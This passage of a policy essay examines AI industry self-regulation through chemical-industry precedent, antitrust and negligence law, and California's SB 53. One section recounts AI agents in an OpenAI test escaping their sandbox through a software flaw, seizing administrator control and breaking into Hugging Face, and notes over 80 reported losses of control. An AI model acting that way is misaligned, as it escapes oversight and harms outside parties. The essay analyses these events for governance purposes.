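Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, thinks that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the danger. This probably goes too far, because outside evaluators who find a fault can reduce risk even if no law required the evaluation. But Pascal is right that a pledge doesn't change the race, since a signatory that delays a model to satisfy its auditor still loses customers to one that doesn't.

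In August the White House agreed with the largest AI companies on a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. It kept the details private, which annoyed smaller laboratories, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). Those laboratories cannot meet a standard they aren't allowed to read. If large developers later cite such a standard as a sign of a responsible company, their smaller competitors will have good reason to suspect the motive.

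### What happened in the chemical industry

The chemical industry has tried something similar for much longer. In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Chemical companies feared strict new laws and a collapse of public trust. By the end of the decade, the American industry's main trade association required its members to adopt Responsible Care, a programme of principles and codes of practice in areas such as pollution prevention and plant safety. In its early years the programme did not require outside verification or set explicit penalties for members that fell short.

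In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether members of the programme improved faster than other companies. They followed chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, using a federal register in which factories report their releases of toxic chemicals. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for a plant of its size and type.

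Members improved more slowly than non-members, and they had tended to be dirtier than comparable companies to begin with. Emissions fell across the industry in these years, so a member could truthfully advertise its progress while falling behind companies that had made no such commitment.

King and Lenox did not assign companies to the programme at random, so members' emissions may have been harder to cut than non-members'. Non-members may also have copied some of the programme's practices, which would hide part of its benefit. But *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, reached a similar result with a different method. It matched members' plants with statistically similar ones and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%.

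The programme did well at preventing accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, estimates that it cut the likelihood of an accident at a member's plant by roughly two-thirds. A plausible explanation is that companies had a selfish reason to use what they learned about preventing explosions, which destroy their own property and injure their own staff, whereas pollution mostly harms other people.

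If AI developers behave in the same way, the accord should be better at preventing incidents that hurt the signatories, such as a model breaking into its developer's computers or causing a public scandal, than at preventing harm that falls mainly on others, such as a model giving useful help to a foreign criminal group. The comparison isn't exact, because the accord calls for the outside assessment that early Responsible Care lacked. But an assessor who can't publish findings or impose penalties may not make much difference.

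In *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003), Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared the environmental programmes of four trade associations. Their results suggest that poor performers are drawn to a programme that improves their image with little effort, unless the association shows that it will expel them. An AI association that wanted its members to follow its rules would therefore need the power to punish them.

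### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning an association, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that might have this power. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, which draws on reporting by The Information, it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. In late September the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and their working group had discussed several well-known people as possible chief executives.

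This would fill some of the gaps in the accord. Certified auditors would have to meet a definition of competence and independence, and a common test would let outsiders compare one developer's model with another's. The three companies have not announced how the authority would enforce its standards.

They originally wanted the federal government to oversee the new authority, but they went ahead without government oversight when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Losing that oversight matters because their model is FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms with powers that rest on federal law. A broker who dislikes FINRA's rules can't resign and carry on trading with the public, but a developer that dislikes the new authority's rules could leave and keep operating. A developer that never joined would not be bound by those rules.

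Bill Gates argued in September that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg has also criticised it. They can point to the authority's membership, because if the three founders write the standards, they will have a strong interest in the result as well as expert knowledge of the systems. The founders could choose standards that they already meet and that a newer company would find expensive to meet, or they could choose weak standards and use the authority's name to reassure the public.

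The founders could strengthen the authority by persuading cloud providers, insurers and large customers to deal only with companies it had certified. Developer C would then have to comply with a private safety standard it had never agreed to, or lose much of its market. The standard would begin to bind outsiders in practice, and C might consider an antitrust challenge.

### How American antitrust law works

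The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little. A bakery that promises all its bread to one café, for example, cannot sell it to another. So since 1911 the Supreme Court has read the law as banning only unreasonable restraints.

Courts condemn some agreements between competitors without asking whether they did any good. The main examples are agreements to fix prices or divide up customers or territories. Judges have seen enough of these to presume they are harmful.

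For most other agreements, courts apply the *rule of reason*, which usually has the following steps.

1. The person who sues must show that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices, reducing choice or slowing innovation.
2. The companies must then show that it also helps competition, for example by making a new product possible or giving buyers better information.
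3. The person who sues can reply that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with a less restrictive agreement.
4. If necessary, the court weighs the harm against the benefit.

Suppose developers A and B agree to use the same test for hacking ability and publish their models' scores. A rival, C, complains that the test makes its model look bad. A and B would probably win by answering that customers couldn't previously compare models, and that C can still sell its model and dispute the score. If A and B also agreed not to sell any model that scored above 50, they would be removing products from the market, and better information for customers would no longer justify the whole agreement.

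The Justice Department can prosecute companies and executives for the plainest violations of competition law. Customers and competitors can sue for three times their losses, and each company in an illegal agreement can be liable for the full amount.

### When safety is the excuse

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an argument that AI developers might also make, that protecting the public is a good reason to compete less. The society's code of ethics prohibited engineers from competing on price for a project, so a customer had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and so to dangerous buildings.

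The Court held that Congress had already chosen competition as the general rule, and that companies cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful in their industry. It therefore did not consider whether the society was right about building safety. The society would have to ask Congress for any exception.

Developers who want to slow down together cannot rely on their best argument, that competition makes everyone careless, because the Court has held that antitrust judges may not accept it. The Court still allowed for professional rules that help a market work better, so developers could defend a rule that stops false safety claims or helps buyers judge quality.

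Two later cases concern private bodies that write safety standards. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), Hydrolevel, a small company, had developed a new safety device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of the leading manufacturer sat on the committee that interpreted the engineering society's boiler code. He helped draft a letter asking whether devices of this type met the code, and the committee's chairman helped produce an official reply that cast doubt on them. The manufacturer's salespeople then showed the reply to Hydrolevel's customers. The Supreme Court held the society liable, although it was a nonprofit that had gained nothing, because the men had acted with its apparent authority.

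*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a vote on the electrical code that the National Fire Protection Association publishes and many American governments adopt as law. A manufacturer had proposed that the code allow plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Allied Tube and other makers of steel pipes recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. Allied Tube argued that antitrust law protects attempts to influence governments, and that it had only been trying to influence a code that governments would later adopt. The Supreme Court disagreed, because a private association whose members have a commercial interest in its decisions is not a legislature.

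Neither ruling makes private safety standards illegal. In *Allied Tube* the Court accepted that they can benefit consumers when they rest on expert judgement and when the procedure keeps companies with a financial interest from biasing the result. The Standards Authority would therefore be legally safer with three features that a fair public process also needs: committees on which independent experts outnumber the founders' employees, published reasons and a right of appeal for C.

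A 2004 law gives some further protection to standards bodies that use an open and balanced process and notify the authorities of their work. Courts must judge that work under the rule of reason, and the bodies are liable only for actual damages, not triple damages. The protection doesn't extend to the companies that take part.

### Which agreements are risky

How much legal risk an agreement carries depends mainly on how far it limits what companies may sell and whether outsiders can ignore it.

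| Agreement between developers | Likely legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| To warn one another of attacks, flaws or dangerous behaviour in models | Low | It limits nobody's sales, if the companies keep prices and release plans out of it |
| To use the same tests and report results in the same format | Low | Customers can compare models, and anyone can sell a model that scores badly |
| To certify models or auditors | Moderate | A biased certifier can shut out a competitor, as in *Hydrolevel* |
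| To release no model without a certain safeguard | Moderate to high | It removes products from the market, though it may make the remaining ones more trustworthy |
| To slow down training or delay releases | High | It directly limits output and innovation, and *Professional Engineers* rules out the most natural defence |
| To refuse chips, computing power or custom to developers that don't sign | High | It is a boycott by competitors and their suppliers |

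In the related field of cybersecurity, the Justice Department and the FTC jointly advised companies in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about threats was unlikely to break antitrust law.

The closest precedents for a joint slowdown come from the car industry. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the main American carmakers, accusing them of agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting they had done so. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the agreement.

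These carmakers colluded to avoid improving their products, whereas AI developers would be slowing down to make theirs safer. A judge might be sympathetic to that difference, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent an investigation. In 2019 the Justice Department opened an inquiry into whether Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen had broken the law by agreeing with California to meet stricter emission limits than the federal government wanted. It dropped the inquiry a few months later.

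A boycott is the one item in the table that would put real pressure on C. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used to train AI models, has signed the accord. If it agreed with the other five signatories not to sell chips to companies that refused outside audits, C would have to accept an audit or find another supplier. But in *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the Supreme Court allowed a claim against a similar scheme to go ahead. A manufacturer alleged that a trade association had unfairly refused to approve its gas burner and that gas companies had then refused to supply gas for it. Nvidia would face less legal risk if it made the decision alone, since a company can generally choose its customers, although a dominant supplier has less freedom to do so.

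An agreement between rival developers is therefore safest under competition law when members can leave it and outsiders can ignore it, but such an agreement is also the least able to bind anyone.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting a slower pace of AI development, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers sued eleven days before the companies signed the accord.

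The subscribers would first have to show an agreement. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough, because each may have decided independently. Several chief executives could each favour a slower pace simply because OpenAI's models had just broken into another company. The subscribers must also show that they paid more or received less as a result, which will be hard if the companies kept releasing models. If the executives were asking governments to slow AI down, antitrust law protects the request.

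The subscribers' best point is that competitors can reach an understanding in public. The FTC has acted against executives who used calls with investors to invite competitors to raise prices. A chief executive who announces "we will slow down if the others do" could be making a similar invitation, even with an admirable motive. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to rely on conditional commitments, because such a promise works by letting rivals know what they can gain by matching it.

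Even a weak case would worry company lawyers because the damages could be large. In a hypothetical example, if 10 million subscribers pay $240 a year and a slowdown makes the service worth 5% less, subscribers would lose $120 million a year. Triple damages would be $360 million a year, and each company could be liable for the full amount.

### A waiver or clearer guidance

Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could hold talks on safety. Altman thought safety work need not wait for one. Altman is right about warning one another of threats and building common tests, which developers can do now. Amodei is right about an agreement to pause, which would carry a serious legal risk without a waiver.

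Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. There is a good case for this position, because the companies that would benefit from an exemption are among the richest in the world, and talks about safety can easily turn to release dates, customers and prices. Guidance can rule out particular subjects, and officials can update it quickly as models change.

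In 2020 the US Justice Department reviewed a plan by Eli Lilly and five other drug companies to share information about factory capacity for Covid-19 antibody treatments. The department said it didn't intend to challenge the plan, on the understanding that the companies wouldn't exchange prices. AI developers could submit a draft agreement on testing or incident reports for review in the same way.

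But a letter of this kind only describes what the Justice Department intends to do. It doesn't stop customers from suing, so it would not have protected the companies from the chatbot subscribers. Protection from private lawsuits needs a statute, and one already exists for some emergencies. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence. Officials used it during the pandemic to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Using it for a slowdown in AI would require an administration that wanted a slowdown, and Trump has promised not to "stifle" the technology.

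Guidance is probably enough to let rival developers cooperate on warnings, tests and incident reports. A joint pause would need an exemption from competition law, and Congress should be wary of granting one unless a public body supervises the agreement and can end it. Otherwise the companies could limit competition, and the public would have only their word that they were doing so for safety.

Even a complete exemption would only permit A and B to agree. It would not stop B from leaving or oblige C to join. Antitrust law does let A and B jointly ask Congress for a rule that covers all three. The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961, even when the lobbyists hope to restrain their competitors.

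## How courts could turn one developer's practice into a standard for others

A court can hold a developer to a standard that the developer never agreed to. Suppose a hacker uses developer B's model to shut down a hospital. The hospital can sue B for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care, and a judge or jury will decide whether B was careful enough. B can't defend itself by saying that it never signed a pledge or joined an association. The hospital can also cite developer A's safeguards as evidence of what B could have done.

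### What the hospital has to prove

Negligence in the United States is mostly state law, so the details vary, but anyone who sues generally has to prove four things.

1. **Duty.** B owed the hospital reasonable care. Courts readily recognise a duty not to cause foreseeable physical injury. They are more hesitant when the loss is purely financial or when a criminal did the immediate damage.
2. **Breach.** B fell below the standard of care, the level of caution a court expects of a reasonable person or firm.
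3. **Causation.** The hospital would probably have escaped the attack if B had taken proper care, and the attack was a foreseeable result of B's carelessness.
4. **Damage.** The hospital suffered a real loss. A reckless release that happens to hurt nobody gives nobody a negligence claim.

A's practice bears mainly on breach. Suppose A had published a safety case describing a filter on hacking requests, and had run it on its service for a year before the attack. The hospital could use this to show that developers knew of the danger, that a filter worked and that a company could afford one.

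B might reply that A is ten times its size, or that B's customers are security firms that need the answers A's filter blocks. B might have used a different safeguard that worked as well. It could also argue that A is unusually careful, and that the law requires reasonable care rather than the best care anyone provides.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that voluntary AI standards already have legal force through negligence law. Their main example is the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US government's standards institute. "Legal force" is a little strong, because a voluntary standard is only evidence of reasonable care, and a court may reject it. But a court may also accept that evidence against a developer that never adopted the standard.

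### The tugboats without radios

In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio. Other tugs on the same route had picked up the storm warnings and taken shelter. The owner of the *Hooper* and *Montrose* could argue that it had followed normal practice, since few owners supplied radios.

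In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand rejected this defence. He accepted that reasonable care is usually the care an industry commonly takes, but held that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful new device. "Courts must in the end say what is required," he wrote. A radio cost little compared with a cargo, and the tugs that had sheltered showed that radios worked.

B therefore can't excuse a missing filter just by showing that most developers don't have one, and A can still be liable even if it is the most careful company in the industry. The court can use A's practice as evidence of what is possible, but it decides for itself what is required, so A doesn't end up judging its competitor.

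Hand may have understated how common radios were. The trial judge had found that nearly all coastal tugs carried one, though captains had often bought the radios themselves. Courts also defer to custom more in some fields than in others. They have traditionally judged doctors by the normal practice of their profession, and AI developers might ask for the same treatment. Their case would be weak because their customs are only a few years old and arose among companies racing each other.

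Unlike a statute, a verdict against B also wouldn't formally bind developer C, and another jury could disagree about the same filter. An appeal court's ruling would apply more widely, but it would probably settle a general question, such as whether developers owe any duty to the victims of hackers, and only for one state. Negligence law requires every developer within a court's jurisdiction to take reasonable care, but it rarely sets a fixed limit such as a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000.

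### Weighing a safeguard against the risk

Hand later offered a formula for reasonable care, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), another case about a barge. Applied to a single safeguard, it makes leaving the safeguard out negligent if

cost of the safeguard < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the loss.

Suppose a filter would cost B $20 million a year and cut the yearly chance of an attack that costs hospitals and other victims $10 billion from 0.5% to 0.1%. The filter would reduce expected losses by 0.4% × $10 billion, or $40 million a year. That is twice what the filter costs, so B looks negligent for leaving it out.

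Now suppose the two percentages come only from A's safety case, and the experts in court dispute them.

| Whose estimate | Chance without filter | Chance with filter | Expected saving | Is omitting a $20 million filter negligent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's safety case | 0.5% | 0.1% | $40 million | Yes |
| An expert who thinks hackers would get round the filter | 0.5% | 0.4% | $10 million | No |
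| An expert who thinks A exaggerated the danger | 0.1% | 0.02% | $8 million | No |
| An expert who thinks A underestimated the danger | 1% | 0.2% | $80 million | Yes |

The verdict changes if the filter reduces the risk by less than 0.2 percentage points, and nobody can measure the chance of such a rare event that precisely.

The hospital could show A's safety case to the jury as evidence that B had received a warning. But American courts restrict the use of out-of-court statements as proof that their content is true. To prove the 0.5% figure, the hospital would normally need an expert to defend it under questioning and explain why tests on A's model reveal anything about B's. The judge could exclude the expert's opinion if the expert's method seemed unreliable.

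If the jury finds both sides equally convincing, the hospital loses, because it has the burden of proof. An engineer might instead give equal weight to the savings of $40 million and $10 million, expect to save $25 million, and install the filter.

A safeguard's cost also includes any harm it does to the product. Robin Feldman, a law professor at UC Law San Francisco, expects courts to weigh an alleged defect against the effect of fixing it, according to the Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*. If B's filter also stopped legitimate security researchers from doing work worth $30 million a year, its total cost would be $50 million, and B could reasonably leave it out even on A's estimates.

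Jurors rarely do this arithmetic. Judges usually tell them to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, and A's example may then influence them more than either side's percentages.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-known test of how courts will treat a frontier developer began in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of an experimental model and had left out the filters it uses in its public products. The agents were not supposed to have internet access.

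Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that has sued OpenAI, bases its account largely on reports by OpenAI and METR. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges the following sequence of events.

- **By 26 May:** agents reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, a software tool inside the test environment.
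- **26 June:** agents took administrator control of the tool.
- **5 July:** OpenAI took the compromised tool offline.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed the tests.
- **10 and 11 July:** agents used leaked credentials and a malicious dataset to break into Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part.

In a negligence case, much would depend on what OpenAI knew when it resumed testing. If it understood that its agents had escaped, restarting within two days looks careless. If it didn't, the jury would have to decide whether reasonable monitoring would have revealed the escape. A rival's practice could matter here, because OpenAI would struggle to argue that continuous monitoring was impractical if Anthropic or Google DeepMind had been doing it in similar tests.

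A court can't rule on what reasonable care required unless the victim asks it to. Hugging Face is the obvious company to bring such a case, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI to publish the records of what the agents did and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group sued because Hugging Face hadn't.

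### The lawsuits

Others have sued OpenAI, but mostly under different laws. The table covers four cases and draws on Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026), Bot Mutiny, LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) and Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026).

| Who sued, and when in 2026 | Defendants | Main claims | What they want |
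|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, 1 June | OpenAI and Sam Altman | Negligence, defective product and deceptive practices, over ChatGPT | Penalties and limits on collecting children's data. In September Florida also asked for a temporary ban on developing models without independent oversight |
| LASST, 29 September | OpenAI | Unfair competition, based on California's computer crime law | A court order against further unauthorised access, but no damages |
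| Four advocacy groups, 12 November | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business | Unfair competition | A halt to further development |
| California, 16 November | OpenAI | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Changes to OpenAI's practices, repayment of losses and civil penalties |

Florida's lawsuit alleges negligence, but the state filed it before the attack and over harm to ChatGPT's users. California's unfair competition law lets people sue over unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole public shares, such as public safety.

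LASST had to show that it had been injured itself, and it relies on the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the incident. It also cites a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars developers from arguing in their defence that their AI "autonomously caused the harm". Developers can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable or they caused it.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* begins with OpenAI's own words and conduct rather than its rivals' practices. The state alleges that OpenAI warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, assured the public that it tested models in secure and monitored environments, and then broke its internal policies. The state argues that this made the attack "entirely foreseeable". It adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its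 agents more than 80 times during testing.

OpenAI responded that the state had singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and its stronger safeguards. It calls LASST's suit "completely without merit". The California case is less than three weeks old, and the state still has to prove its allegations.

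If other careful companies had the same problem, that would be some evidence that no reliable solution existed. But under *The T.J. Hooper*, a shared failing isn't a complete defence if a practical precaution was available. OpenAI's answer also makes it harder for any developer to claim it couldn't have foreseen the problem.

The four advocacy groups go further. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they argue that none of the five companies can reliably control its models. They quote the companies' own warnings rather than holding up one developer as an example to the others. One of these warnings is a 2025 estimate by Anthropic's chief executive of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" with AI. Such a guess about the future of AI is weak evidence about any particular model, and a judge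 may well think that a legislature should decide whether to halt an industry.

OpenAI's new safeguards could matter more in later cases against other companies than in a case against OpenAI. American courts generally don't let a plaintiff prove a company's negligence by pointing to improvements it made after an accident, because that would discourage improvements. The rule usually protects only the company that made them. If another developer's agents escaped next year, the victim could cite OpenAI's changes to show that the developer had safer options.

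A win for California would bind only OpenAI directly. But if the judge ordered continuous monitoring of every test, rivals would have a good idea of what a court might expect from them. The penalties are harder to predict. At $2,500 per violation, 80 escapes would cost each defendant only $200,000 if the court counted each escape as one violation. If it counted each of 10 million misled users, the total would be $25 billion.

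### Broken promises and silent rivals

A company can also face legal action for misdescribing its safeguards, even if they are better than a competitor's. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The Commission doesn't have to show that the safeguards were inadequate.

Suppose developer A tells customers that it monitors every test of its models, but actually monitors 95% of them. Developer B monitors none and has never mentioned monitoring. A may have deceived its customers and B probably hasn't, although B is much less careful.

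The FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers by the end of September 2026, Bot Mutiny reports. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the agency demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly including some on safety incidents and safeguards. Investigators can use such documents to compare what each company promised with what it did. If they found that Anthropic had broken a promise, Anthropic might face an order to keep it, but a rival that had never made the promise would have no new duty.

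Silence doesn't protect B completely. A statement can mislead by leaving out something important, and the FTC can also act against practices that are unfair rather than deceptive. To prove unfairness, it must show that a practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court allowed the agency to use this power against a hotel company with poor cybersecurity. The court thought the FTC's published guide and its earlier complaints against other companies could have helped Wyndham see what the law required. Action against one developer could warn others in the same way, but unfairness is harder to prove than a false statement.

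The law therefore gives developers a reason to promise less. A detailed safety framework helps the public, but it also lets lawyers check the developer's conduct against its promises, and a frank warning about risk becomes evidence that the developer knew of the danger. Many courts reduce this problem in negligence cases by treating a company's internal rules as evidence of reasonable care, not as the standard itself. Laws such as California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework, also make it harder for developers to disclose nothing.

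### Catastrophes, insurers and boards

Courts mostly act after someone has suffered harm. They can sometimes forbid dangerous conduct in advance, as Florida and the advocacy groups are asking them to do, but a judge needs strong evidence to do so.

Causation is another obstacle, especially when criminals can choose between models. Suppose the hacker who attacked the hospital would have had a 70% chance of succeeding with a rival's open-weight model. B's filter would then have had only a 30% chance of saving the hospital, so the hospital can't show that the filter would probably have prevented the attack. The more careless developers there are, the easier it is for each of them to escape liability this way. The problem is smaller when a developer's own agents do the damage, as at Hugging Face.

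The largest possible losses also exceed what any company could pay. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 billion a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. It prevents $10 billion a year in expected losses, so it is worth buying. But a company with $1 trillion in assets can lose only those assets, so the safeguard reduces the company's own expected losses by $1 billion a year. The company would therefore lose money on the safeguard even if a court were certain to hold it liable for the full damage.

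Nuclear power raises a similar problem. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a nuclear accident in the United States at the most insurance the industry can obtain. Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap limits compensation but not the harm.

Still, liability can change a company's behaviour long before a trial. If an insurer charges B an extra $30 million a year for lacking a filter that costs $20 million, B will save money by installing one. The insurer may well judge B against A's practice. Kierans and colleagues cite nuclear security research by Decker and Rauhut, which found that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judge operators on how well they manage risk, not just on whether they meet the legal minimum.

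Directors of an AI developer incorporated in Delaware could face a shareholder suit if they ignored its most serious risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue directors of an ice cream company after contaminated products killed three people. He alleged that the board had no system for overseeing food safety. If a similar claim were brought against an AI developer's directors, a rival's safety case would make it harder for them to say they hadn't known what to ask.

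Insurance works best for losses that are frequent enough to price and small enough to pay. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint. An insurer can charge a developer a higher premium for weak ransomware protection, but it can't charge more for carelessness about a disaster it refuses to cover.

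## Laws that hold each developer to its own safety plan

A legislature can act before a victim sues or an insurer sets a price. It could write a detailed safety standard for AI models, but legislators know much less about the models than developers do, and a rule that fits this year's models may not fit next year's. California, New York and the European Union have all taken a lighter approach, requiring each developer to write, disclose and follow a safety plan but leaving much of its content to the developer.

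The criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a scheme like this in 1982 and called it enforced self-regulation. Each company would write its own rules, a public agency would approve them or send them back as too weak, and the state would punish a company that broke them. California adopted the first and last steps but not the agency's approval.

### How two companies can obey the same law

Imagine that a law of this kind applies to a strict developer, A, and a lax one, B. They write the following plans.

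| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest acceptable yearly risk of a mass-casualty disaster | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Outside testing before release | Four weeks, by two teams | "Where appropriate" |
| If a model exceeds the limit | No release | Senior managers decide |

Each company then finishes a model with an estimated yearly risk of 1 in 3,000. The law requires A to hold its model back but allows B to release its own the same day, without outside testing.

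The law has turned A's promise into a legal duty, but only for A. B also has to follow its own plan, but that plan requires very little. A would have had more freedom if it had promised less. The vague phrase "where appropriate" protects B further, because it would be hard to prove that B had broken its plan.

Having to describe its thresholds publicly does put B at some disadvantage. Customers and journalists can compare them with A's, and a lawyer for a future victim can show them to a jury. How much this matters depends on whether those people pay attention and whether B needs their goodwill.

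### What California requires

California's version is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The act, available in the AI-law database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

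Only large developers have to write a safety plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. It must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including:

- the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities
- the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them
- its use of outside assessors
- the security of its unreleased model weights
- the risks of using its own models internally.

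The statute doesn't prescribe an approach. A developer that hires outside assessors only when its managers see a need can meet the requirement to address outside assessment by saying so.

SB 53 requires the plan to address catastrophic risks, which it defines as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The law lets each developer decide how likely such a disaster may be, so A's limit of 1 in 10,000 and B's of 1 in 1,000 would both be lawful.

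The definition excludes dangerous information that the public can already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't use this exception to ignore its model's help with a weapon just because a competitor's chatbot offers the same help.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. They must send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Companies can remove trade secrets and security details from published documents, but must describe the kind of material they removed and keep the full version for five years.

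### Breaking the plan and changing it

A large developer violates SB 53 if it does any of the following:

- fails to publish or send a required document
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its plan, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- fails to follow its own plan.

Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on how serious it is. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so neither A nor anyone harmed by B's model can take B to court under SB 53. The penalty also applies only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must by law report incidents and tell the truth about their risks, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

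When the law requires a developer to follow its plan, a court can make the final decision about what the plan means. When xAI released a coding model that exceeded its published limit on dishonesty, the company argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models, and its critics could only disagree. Under SB 53, the Attorney General could ask a judge to decide whether that was a fair reading.

California's attorney general has to learn of a violation before he can act on it. SB 53 helps by protecting employees who work on catastrophic risk. A company may not punish them for telling the authorities that it has broken the law, which includes breaking its own safety plan. Large developers must also give these employees a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company.

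But a developer can change its plan. It must review the plan at least once a year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification. No official has to accept the justification. B could weaken its plan, release a model the next day and explain the change a few weeks later. An attentive reader might notice sooner, because B's release report would have to summarise how it had followed the plan.

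A company can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the legal document. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Two months later it revised the voluntary policy to drop its pledge to pause. Even if the pledge had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing a new version and its reasons.

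### The first year in California

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report led by Scott Singer, explains why California made SB 53 so modest. Policymakers risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own precautions and disclose their reasons, and public bodies check the companies' claims. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned after vetoing a stronger bill, SB 1047.

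After a year, California relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they say. Ziosi and colleagues call the state's law a critical first step, but they think the state needs better ways to evaluate models and more information about serious incidents. They also consider some basic questions open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their plans should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

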